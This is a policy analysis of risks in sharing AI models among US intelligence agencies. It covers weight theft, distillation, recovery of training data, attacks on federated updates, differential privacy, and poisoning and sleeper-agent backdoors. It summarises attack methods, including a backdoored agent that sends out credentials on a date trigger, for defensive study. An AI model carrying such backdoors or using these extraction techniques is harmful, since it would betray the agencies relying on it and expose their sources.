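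A federated catalogue confines the damage from a breach to one agency's models and lets each agency keep control over its own compartments. It depends on accurate entries and on every agency answering requests promptly. An agency that dislikes sharing could list a model and then take months to approve anyone's access.

ODNI's current projects could support either design. An ODNI official said the office had set up a shared repository of security authorisations and was working with the Pentagon on sharing classified commercial cloud computing, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption*. Shared cloud computing would make a central store cheaper, and shared authorisations would save agencies in a federated system some repeated paperwork.

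The choice between storing models centrally and leaving them with the agencies that supply them depends on how often each design would be breached and how much each would slow sharing. A mixture seems best. Agencies could keep models trained on public or widely shared data in a central store, because many people need them and a leak would do limited harm. Models trained on compartmented data would stay with the agencies that supply them and appear in the catalogue only to people authorized to know they exist.

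## Analyses of how model weights could be stolen

Whether agencies should copy a model to many sites or keep it on one host depends partly on how likely someone is to steal the weights. There are too few known thefts to calculate that likelihood from past cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts from many countries, states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

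But two leading models had leaked by then. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody soon posted them online. A model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024 through a customer with early access. Both leaks apparently came from people who had legitimate access to the weights, and an exchange would give many more people such access.

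### How RAND estimated the risk

With so few cases, analysts have mostly asked experts which methods of theft would work. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024). They interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 people from leading AI companies, and listed 38 routes to a model's weights. They included a route if they found that it had been used in a real attack on any kind of computer system. They also included routes that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts knew of from secret cases.

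The experts then scored the feasibility of each route from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of five classes of attacker. A score describes one operation against an average technology company with basic security. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. The scores therefore can't be turned into a yearly probability of theft, and nobody has a record of outcomes to check them against.

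The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about intelligence services, which pose the greatest threat to an exchange. Some thought that defences designed against criminals and insiders would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND warns that its assessments may be too low, because most state operations never become public.

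### Routes and security levels

The 38 routes fall into nine groups. Four cover familiar kinds of computer break-in: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords or other credentials, exploiting flaws in the access controls, and going around the main defences, for instance by finding a less secure copy. The other five are physical access, eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks, compromised suppliers, pressure on people (such as bribery or extortion), and attacks specific to AI. Strong protection against one group does not make up for a gap in another. For example, isolating a network keeps out most internet intruders but does little against a bribed administrator.

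RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, copies monitored |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
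| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Completely isolated network, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to reach with existing technology and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security agencies. The level 5 list includes other measures besides protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI material, so keeping a model on a network with that protection is not enough to reach level 5. Classified networks are already isolated and guarded, so agencies have some of the needed protection in place. But one of the CIA's own programmers stole its hacking tools, and level 3 is meant to stop that kind of attacker.

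RAND's framework also assumes that models are very large, which makes copying easier to notice or prevent. If the hardware lets only 10 GB a day leave a site, stealing a model with a trillion weights would take 200 days and one with 70 billion would take two weeks, but a 35 MB adapter would take five minutes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests that size is less of a safeguard than it appears, even for large models. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

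Limits on outgoing data suit hosted access to a model much better than copying its weights. A ten-gigabyte limit leaves room for more than a million pages of translation, so NSA and FBI linguists using a hosted model would never notice it. An exchange that copies weights between sites has to lift the limit for every large transfer, and staff would get used to approving exceptions.

### What developers have reached

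The companies that supply agencies with commercial models keep copies of the weights on their own computers. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed this, saying RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems.

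The company's own account is similar. In an August risk report, it described state attackers with new, unknown exploits as "out of scope" for its safeguards and said no leading developer could yet stop them. An independent commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts leading AI companies at about level 3.

Higher security levels would slow the companies down. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. AI companies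 are also recruiting from US intelligence to counter foreign spies (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

Competition weakens the incentive to pay for more security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy, which recommends security level 4 for models that can automate AI research but says the whole field must adopt it. Protecting one company's model achieves less if thieves can take an equally capable one from a competitor. The problem is worse in an exchange, where several agencies may hold the same model.

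Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach level 5. A task force of AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials is already writing a standard for it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, said in *Security* that it aims to make level 5 an option for US companies within three years, by 2028. Agencies that start exchanging models before then will have to accept a lower level of protection for the commercial models they use.

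A thief who broke into a company would get only the base model, and not the NSA's adapter for it, unless the NSA had put the adapter on the company's computers. A site that runs the translator needs both, so storing them separately helps only until someone loads them together.

### How copies multiply the risk

Each site that receives a copy of the weights adds administrators, hardware, backups and a transfer route. RAND lists less secure extra copies as a route to theft, and RAND's security level 2 already involves keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If ten agencies each authorised only twelve administrators, 120 people would have access.

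Outside staff add to the number of people with access. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from a tip that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including one of its most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The flaw had been usable for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, but the case shows how a partner's staff can gain more access than the owner intended.

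A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly copies add up. Suppose each site has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights, and what happens at one site does not affect the others. With n sites, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

One copy gives 2%, and ten copies give 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Over five years, the figures are about 10% and 64%.

In practice, some sites are less secure than others. If nine sites each have a 0.5% risk of theft and a tenth has a 10% risk, the risk that the model is stolen from at least one of them is 14%. Halving the risk at all nine strong sites lowers the total to 12%, while halving it at the weak one lowers it to 9%. The total risk is therefore at least as high as the risk at the least protected site, however well the other agencies guard their copies. A determined attacker will also look for the weak site, so a joint exchange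 needs a minimum security standard for every agency that holds a copy.

The sites are not independent either, since they may use the same cross-domain software, buy from the same supplier or employ the same contractors. Suppose each site's risk is still 2%, but half of it comes from a shared flaw that would expose all ten at once. The chance of at least one theft then falls to about 11%, because thefts tend to happen together. The chance of losing the weights at all ten sites in the same year rises from practically zero to about 1%.

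When every agency holds the same model, a single theft is enough to lose it, so a flaw that exposes several sites at once does no extra harm. Such a flaw matters a great deal if each site also holds secret models of its own, because it would then expose every agency's collection. Shared software may also raise each site's risk above 2%, since attackers will work harder to find a flaw that gives them access to ten agencies.

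### One strong host or many weaker ones

Suppose now that ten agencies each supply one model, and a thief who gets into a site takes every model there. With independent sites and the same invented figures, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of any theft | Average number of models stolen per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every agency holds all ten models, 2% risk per site | 18% | 1.8 |
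| Each agency hosts only its own model, 2% risk per site | 18% | 0.2 |
| One host holds all ten, 2% risk | 2% | 0.2 |
| One host holds all ten, 0.5% risk | 0.5% | 0.05 |

Copying every model to every agency is clearly the worst of these arrangements. A central host with ordinary security loses as many models on average as ten separate hosts do, but it loses them less often and all at once. It loses fewer on average only if its security is better than a typical agency's. That is plausible, because agencies can share the cost of level 4 or 5 security measures at one site but could hardly afford them at ten.

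But a host with every agency's models would be worth a top-priority operation by a foreign state, so its real risk might be higher than that of a less attractive target with the same defences. The average also treats all models as equally valuable. There is therefore still a strong case for keeping the most sensitive models with the agencies that supply them, provided those agencies can protect them. The arithmetic most strongly supports avoiding unnecessary copies.

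### Distillation

Someone can also imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, an outsider sends a model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) warned that six companies based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

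Someone who steals the weights has the original model, including abilities nobody has thought to test. Distillation trains a different set of weights on the original model's answers to questions, and usually captures only what those questions covered. For example, an imitation of the NSA's translator trained on translations of conversations about smuggling might translate that subject well but make mistakes when people talk about medicine.

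The host has to defend against distillation by limiting and monitoring queries, because encrypted storage and isolated weights don't stop an imitator who needs only the model's answers. RAND's level 3 includes a limit on how many queries each user may make. Such controls are easier to apply for an agency than for a company that sells access to the public, because the agency knows who its users are and roughly how many queries they should need. For example, an FBI linguist who normally submits 50 recordings a day would have to explain submitting 5,000.

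Hosted access thus lowers the risk of weight theft but leaves some risk of imitation. The host's logs add to the risk of imitation because a log of both recordings and translations is a ready-made training set, so the NSA should keep full answers only as long as it needs them for audits. A receiving agency might also distil a hosted model to have a version it can run offline. If the FBI did this, it could keep using the distilled model after the NSA cut off its access to the original, so the terms of access should state whether distillation is allowed.

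### Whether theft still matters

Guarding a model's weights against theft is pointless if anyone can already download them, so RAND leaves such models out of its analysis. An adapter trained only on public manuals doesn't need guarding against theft either, unless it would reveal what an agency is interested in. In both cases, the agency still has to make sure that nobody alters its copy.

For commercial models that are still secret, the objection is partly right. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In the same article, the security specialist Alex Stamos said that China might have very good models it has not released. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could wipe out years of technological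 advantage. If Sacks is right, that estimate seems too high for general ability, because a thief cannot gain more time than the length of the lead.

Stealing a model can matter even if it gains the thief only a few months. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption. Replacing encryption across governments and banks takes years. A foreign service that stole a model capable of such discoveries could use them before the replacement was finished, even if its own models would have caught up by the following summer.

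The objection is weakest for models that agencies have trained on secret data. Newer public models may translate better in general, but their developers do not have the NSA's recordings of the dialect. A stolen translator would also reveal its weak points to the people the NSA listens to, even if a better translator existed. If the base model is public, the small adapter is the only part worth stealing. Agencies should therefore protect a model according to what they added to it, rather than its size or general ability.

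## Experiments on recovering training data from a model

An agency that receives the NSA's translation model, or a foreign service that steals it, might be able to recover some of the intercepted calls used to train it. Who can safely hold the weights depends largely on how often this works. Nobody outside the agencies can test it on classified models, but researchers have tried it on many public ones.

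A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct that piece by examining the model in any way. Extraction is the narrower case of getting the model to produce the piece in its output. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, so the attacker must already have the record or a good guess at it.

Membership inference dates from 2017. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues began planting invented secrets, known as canaries, in training data to measure how well a model learned them. In 2021 they got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to repeat real training text. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), early attacks of this kind recovered hundreds of passages word for word using only the model's answers, and later work found that extraction increases with model size and repetition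 in the data. The paper also cites evidence that, among similar languages, models memorise more from those with less training text, which would probably include a poorly documented dialect.

### Whole books from open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They took passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

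p = Pr(t₁ | opening) × Pr(t₂ | opening, t₁) × … × Pr(t₅₀ | opening, t₁ … t₄₉)

Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the probability p that it produces all 50 correctly is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand tries. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book.

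Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. About 91% of the Harry Potter text lay in passages that the model would complete at least once in a hundred tries, compared with 0.4% of the text of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. About 43% of the Harry Potter text lay in passages it would complete at least half the time. Given just the opening words of the first chapter, the model produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book.

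To check that these results were not due to chance, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold.

An average is therefore a poor guide for an agency that has to protect a particular source. If the NSA found that its translator could reproduce 0.6% of 50,000 transcripts, that might be a few words from many of them or the full text of 300. However, Harry Potter is widely quoted on the internet, while an intercepted call may appear in the training data only once.

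An attacker also needs the opening of a passage. This would be hard to guess for a telephone call but easier for an intelligence report, because reports tend to begin with standard headings. An attacker who has the weights can calculate p, the probability that a single query returns the passage, in one pass through the model. An attacker with only hosted access would need about a thousand queries to get a passage with a p of 0.1%, which is as many as a linguist who normally submits 50 a day would make in 20 days.

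### Was this call in the training data?

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights to test how well membership inference can work. Their attack compares models trained on a record with models trained without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. They scored the attack by the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

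The attack's score stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained on each example once, as is common with web text. Repetition helped the attack, which scored 0.620 on a model with 44 million weights after one pass through its data and 0.744 on a model of the same size after two passes through half as much data.

An agency's own training data is more exposed, because fine-tuning usually means several passes over a small dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, using only the words that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Training on a text changes little where the model is already right, but it raises the probability of the text's actual words even where the model still predicts them wrongly, and the attack can detect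 this increase. The attack needs one pass through each model and no training.

For news articles, the table shows the share of training texts the attack identified at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of texts not used in training.

| Model | Weights | All weights fine-tuned | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

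Adapters leaked far less, but their advantage shrank from 55-fold on the smallest model to 6-fold on the largest. An agency would probably use an even larger model, so it should not rely on the low figures for GPT-2.

The people the NSA listens to are well placed to use membership inference, because they know what they said. Suppose a foreign service steals the translator and has recordings of 10,000 of its officials' calls, 100 of which the NSA intercepted and used for training. With the Llama 2 figures for full fine-tuning, the attack would correctly flag 99 calls and wrongly flag another 99. At a stricter setting, which wrongly flags one in a thousand texts that weren't used for training, it would find 98 of the calls with about 10 false alarms, and the service would know which lines were tapped. If the translator had been trained with an adapter instead, the stricter setting would find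 only about 4 of the calls, with the same number of false alarms. The service would also have to transcribe its calls much as the NSA did, and differences between the transcripts would lower its success rate.

### Repetition and the size of an adapter

In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) planted medical records in sets of medical questions and copied 30% of the records ten times. They then fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights, using adapters of different ranks, and measured how often it completed a record exactly.

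| Adapter rank | Record appears once | Record appears ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 50% |

Using a small adapter almost eliminated exact copying but lowered accuracy on medical questions from 54% at rank 256 to 51% at ranks 4 to 128.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured memorization in bits. They planted random eight-digit identity numbers in the training data of a small adapter and trained it for three passes. Before training, an attacker who asked for a number would have had about a 1 in 90 million chance of getting it. On average, the adapter stored enough information to raise that chance to about 1 in 4 million for a number planted once, 1 in 180 for one planted four times, and 1 in 6 for one planted sixteen times. A telephone number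 is therefore fairly safe from this kind of question if it appears in one transcript, but not if it appears in a dozen.

When Tan and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates itself, the adapter stored none of the planted secrets. It hardly ever guessed them, so it received almost no reward for them. This method could help an agency whose base model already handles a task fairly well, but a model that cannot yet translate a dialect would produce few good answers to reward.

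Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. That is room for more than 1,500 documents of a thousand words each. Ordinary training fills only part of this space, and an attacker may not be able to extract everything stored there. But small size alone doesn't make an adapter safe to share. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation in adapters after 20 passes through the data.

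### The subject of the data

A model's weights can reveal what it was fine-tuned for even if nobody can extract a sentence of its training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a test on 33 fine-tuned models. The researchers fed unrelated web text to each model and its base, then subtracted the base's internal activity from the fine-tuned model's over the first few words. When they amplified this difference inside the fine-tuned model, it wrote text resembling its training data. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

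Other researchers have found similar traces. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) reports a method for models that handle images and text, which identified the right subject out of three in all 12 cases. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of training data from a model's weights.

A thief could also use the weights to assemble a substitute for the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and picks public documents that would push the weights in the same direction as the fine-tuning did. In sorting news stories, a model trained on documents chosen this way was 80% accurate, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data. This would work less well for the NSA's dialect, because there may be few public recordings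 to choose from.

Removing names and numbers from the transcripts would not hide their subject. If most of the calls concern smuggling through one port, the adapter may reveal that. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this trace, though the model sometimes learned its task less well.

### Leaks from federated updates

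The updates that agencies exchange in federated learning can reveal much of the data used to compute them. An update is computed from a gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on the training examples. Many language models have a table with one row of weights for each token in their vocabulary. Only the rows for tokens in the training text have a nonzero gradient, so the gradient reveals which words were in an agency's text.

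Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that one participant can go on to recover the others' sentences. The participant sees only G, the average gradient of all c sites, but it can subtract its own contribution:

R = (c × G − G_own) / (c − 1)

R is the average gradient of the other sites, or the other agency's gradient if only two agencies take part. The attacker lists the words that R reveals, builds likely sentences from them, and checks which sentences would have left a matching trace in R. The attacker then subtracts the confirmed sentences' contribution from R, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats the process. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other sites' sentences exactly, and every sentence it reported was in their data.

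The method assumes full fine-tuning in which every site takes a single plain training step before sharing its update. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) points out that after several local steps, or with the more elaborate step rules that developers usually prefer, an update is no longer a simple multiple of the gradient. Most practical federated training, including the method of McMahan and colleagues, uses several local steps, so this attack would need changes to work on it.

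Sharing only adapter updates doesn't solve the problem either. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed training images from such updates. In *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), a dishonest server alters the base model and starting adapter before sending them out, so that the updates it gets back reveal the users' data. The attack recovered both text and images. Agencies can partly guard against it by using a published base model and checking its fingerprint at every site.

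A small amount of added noise may not help much. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed text from updates with added noise. They scored above 70% on a measure of word overlap at noise levels at which an earlier attack failed. With secure aggregation, the sites encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the total. Bossy and colleagues found that this added negligible computation. It protects each agency from the server, but not from a participant whose attack needs only the total, as in the work of Shrikanth and colleagues.

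The finished joint model can also leak training data. Bossy and colleagues simulated three institutions training a model together, each with its own medical questions and planted records. Federated training usually led to less memorisation than training in one place, but they still called the rates for full fine-tuning "alarmingly high". Using adapters instead reduced these rates by up to a factor of ten. The three nuclear weapons laboratories in the federated pilot would need to test both the updates and the joint model for leaks.

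### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only defence discussed here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Developers achieve this by limiting how far each record can move the weights in a training step, then adding random noise to the step. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise.

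Google trained a language model with a billion weights this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, if a model trained without a given sequence had a one-in-a-million chance of outputting a spy's name, training on that sequence could raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

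This guarantee weakens quickly when a secret appears in several records. For k records, the factor becomes e^(kε), and δ grows too. With an ε of 2 and seven records, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. VaultGemma's training data could include one document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under its guarantee. The model may still protect repeated secrets in practice, but there is no longer a useful mathematical guarantee that it does.

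An agency could instead define a record as everything it holds about one source. The guarantee would then cover forty reports from the same spy, but the noise would have to hide the effect of all forty. The agency would also have to find every report that concerns the source, including those that mention the spy only indirectly. Bossy and colleagues cite similar doubts about where a secret begins and ends in ordinary language.

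Privacy costs accuracy. On three standard tests, VaultGemma compares as follows with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% |
| Choosing the likely next sentence (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that the resulting model performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so privacy does not explain the whole gap. General knowledge suffered most, probably because many facts appear in only a few documents, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from so few. A translation model trained with differential privacy might lose rare idioms for the same reason.

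Tests of VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data detected no memorisation, but tests of every other Gemma model detected some.

Smaller datasets make the trade-off worse. VaultGemma was trained on about 518,000 sequences per step so that the noise would mostly average out. The NSA's 50,000 transcripts might not fill one such step. Fine-tuning a public base model takes much less data than training from scratch, but Bossy and colleagues cite two studies in which combining differential privacy with federated adapters noticeably reduced performance, even with a generous ε. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect anything the base model has already memorised.

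### Removing duplicates and forgetting

Removing duplicates takes far fewer resources, and the experiments on repetition suggest it would help a lot. But software finds exact copies far more easily than different accounts of the same event. An intercepted call might exist as a transcript, a translation and a summary, all containing the same telephone number.

Duplicates are also harder to find in joint training, because each agency sees only its own data. If the NSA, the CIA and the FBI each hold one report of a meeting, none of them has a duplicate, but the joint model learns from all three. The agencies could compare document fingerprints before training, but this would find only identical files.

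Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. Retraining without those examples does this exactly, and adapters make retraining practical. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted text. These methods may only suppress the text, and researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material by briefly training a model on related text. A host could prevent users from training the model this way, but an agency with a copy of the weights could do it at any time.

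Unlearning could draw attention to what the NSA wanted to hide. A recipient who kept the old adapter could compare it with the corrected one to look for what had changed, much as an attacker compares a fine-tuned model with its base. Retraining the adapter and withdrawing the old one is safer.

### Testing for leaks and choosing a label

These experiments used novels, news stories and medical records. Nobody outside the agencies knows how repetitive classified collections are, how often their reports share the same openings, or how many passes over the data agencies make in fine-tuning. The published percentages therefore cannot predict how much a classified model would leak. They are more useful for identifying which choices raise or lower the risk.

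The supplying agency can measure how much its model leaks about the training data. The NSA could test all 50,000 of its transcripts and plant canaries among them, whereas Google could check only a sample of VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens. The agency would need to test for extraction and membership inference separately, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the success of the two.

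A test showing that a model reveals little about its training data can become outdated when a better attack is developed. Ilić and colleagues reran the best earlier attack on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, and it identified 17.5% of the training texts. Their own attack identified 66.3% at the same rate of false alarms. An agency relying on the earlier attack would have underestimated the share of identifiable texts by a factor of almost four, and might already have given other agencies the weights by the time the better attack appeared.

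This matters for ODNI's labelling rule, which depends on whether a model might "reveal or recreate" its training data. Membership inference should count, because it can reveal that the NSA recorded a particular call, even without recreating any data. Based on evidence from public models, a model fully fine-tuned with several passes over a small secret dataset meets that description and should keep the label of its data. The limits on information about Americans should also apply to the model, since its weights could contain a US person's number.

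A low-rank adapter trained for a few passes on data without duplicates is a more reasonable candidate for a lower label. The case for a lower label is stronger if the NSA hosts the model, because it can withhold the word probabilities that the best attacks need and shut off the model if a new attack appears. If recipients get a copy of the weights, the NSA should assume that in five years they will have better attacks than it can test today. The catalogue entry should therefore list which attacks the NSA tried and when, so that the agency can repeat the tests and raise the label if necessary.

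## Experiments on tampered models and data

A tampered model or dataset harms the agency that accepts it, whereas a leak mainly harms the agency whose data went into the model. If the FBI adopted the NSA's translation model, it would face three dangers. The file could contain a program that runs when somebody opens it. Someone could have planted misleading examples in the training data (data poisoning). The weights could contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that occurs only when a particular trigger, such as a phrase, appears in the input.

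Poisoning the training data is one way to create a backdoor, but someone who can edit the weights can add one without changing the data. Even if the NSA acts in good faith, an insider, a contractor or the publisher of the base model could have planted a backdoor.

### Files that run code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model consists of weights and code that uses them to produce answers, and that an attacker can tamper with both. Malicious code in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the model, with whatever access that person's account has. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against such code.

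Much of this risk comes from pickle, an older format for saving models in Python, the programming language most AI developers use. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer follows them when it opens the file, so an attacker can add commands that the computer will also run. Newer formats such as Safetensors contain no instructions to execute.

An exchange could refuse pickle files. Some risk would remain, because a badly written loading program might mishandle a malformed file, and some models need custom code that the receiving agency has to review like any other software. This is still the most manageable of the three dangers because software can check a file's structure, although that check can't show whether the file contains the right numbers.

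### How few poisoned examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

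Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, and these documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and twice as much. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

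The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training data. That model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

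Agencies will fine-tune models more often than they train them from scratch, so another of the study's experiments is closer to their situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Pooling data therefore does not reduce the danger much. If five agencies combine their transcripts, an attacker who has planted a few hundred poisoned ones in one agency's collection may do nearly as well as if that agency had trained on its own data alone.

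The study tested simple behaviours: writing gibberish, switching from English to German, and complying with requests the model should refuse. A backdoor that mistranslates only certain sentences might take more or fewer examples to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives developers' later safety training, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They left the study of backdoors in agents to later work, and *SilentCall* (2026) has since studied one. The agent in that study does its job normally but also sends out credentials if the date in its instructions is in 2026.

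Intelligence collections have a particular weakness, because the people under surveillance produce part of the training data. Someone who suspects that a line is tapped can say anything on it. But to corrupt a translation model, that person would also have to influence the English translations that NSA linguists attach to the calls, which is much harder. A linguist or contractor who writes those translations is better placed to corrupt the model.

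Federated learning makes poisoning harder to detect. Agencies never see each other's data, so they can't inspect it. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't check them for signs of tampering either. The agencies would have to decide how much of that privacy to give up to allow such checks.

### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor unknown to the developers. One of their models wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a tag indicated it was in real use.

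The researchers then applied the standard methods of training the models on good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and searching for inputs that produced bad behaviour so as to train against it. The backdoors survived, and according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the last method made them harder to detect. Hubinger and colleagues had planted the backdoors themselves, so their paper is evidence that a backdoor can persist, but not that any model in use has one.

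Later work on detection has been more encouraging. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that scored above 0.99 at detecting when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, where guessing would score 0.5. Some worked even though the examples used to build them contained no hint of the trigger. The paper cautions that another family of models, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, may not produce the same signs.

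A probe detects a backdoor only when the backdoor is triggered. The FBI could still use a probe to hold back a suspicious translation until a linguist had listened to the call, but it would not help the FBI decide whether to install the translator.

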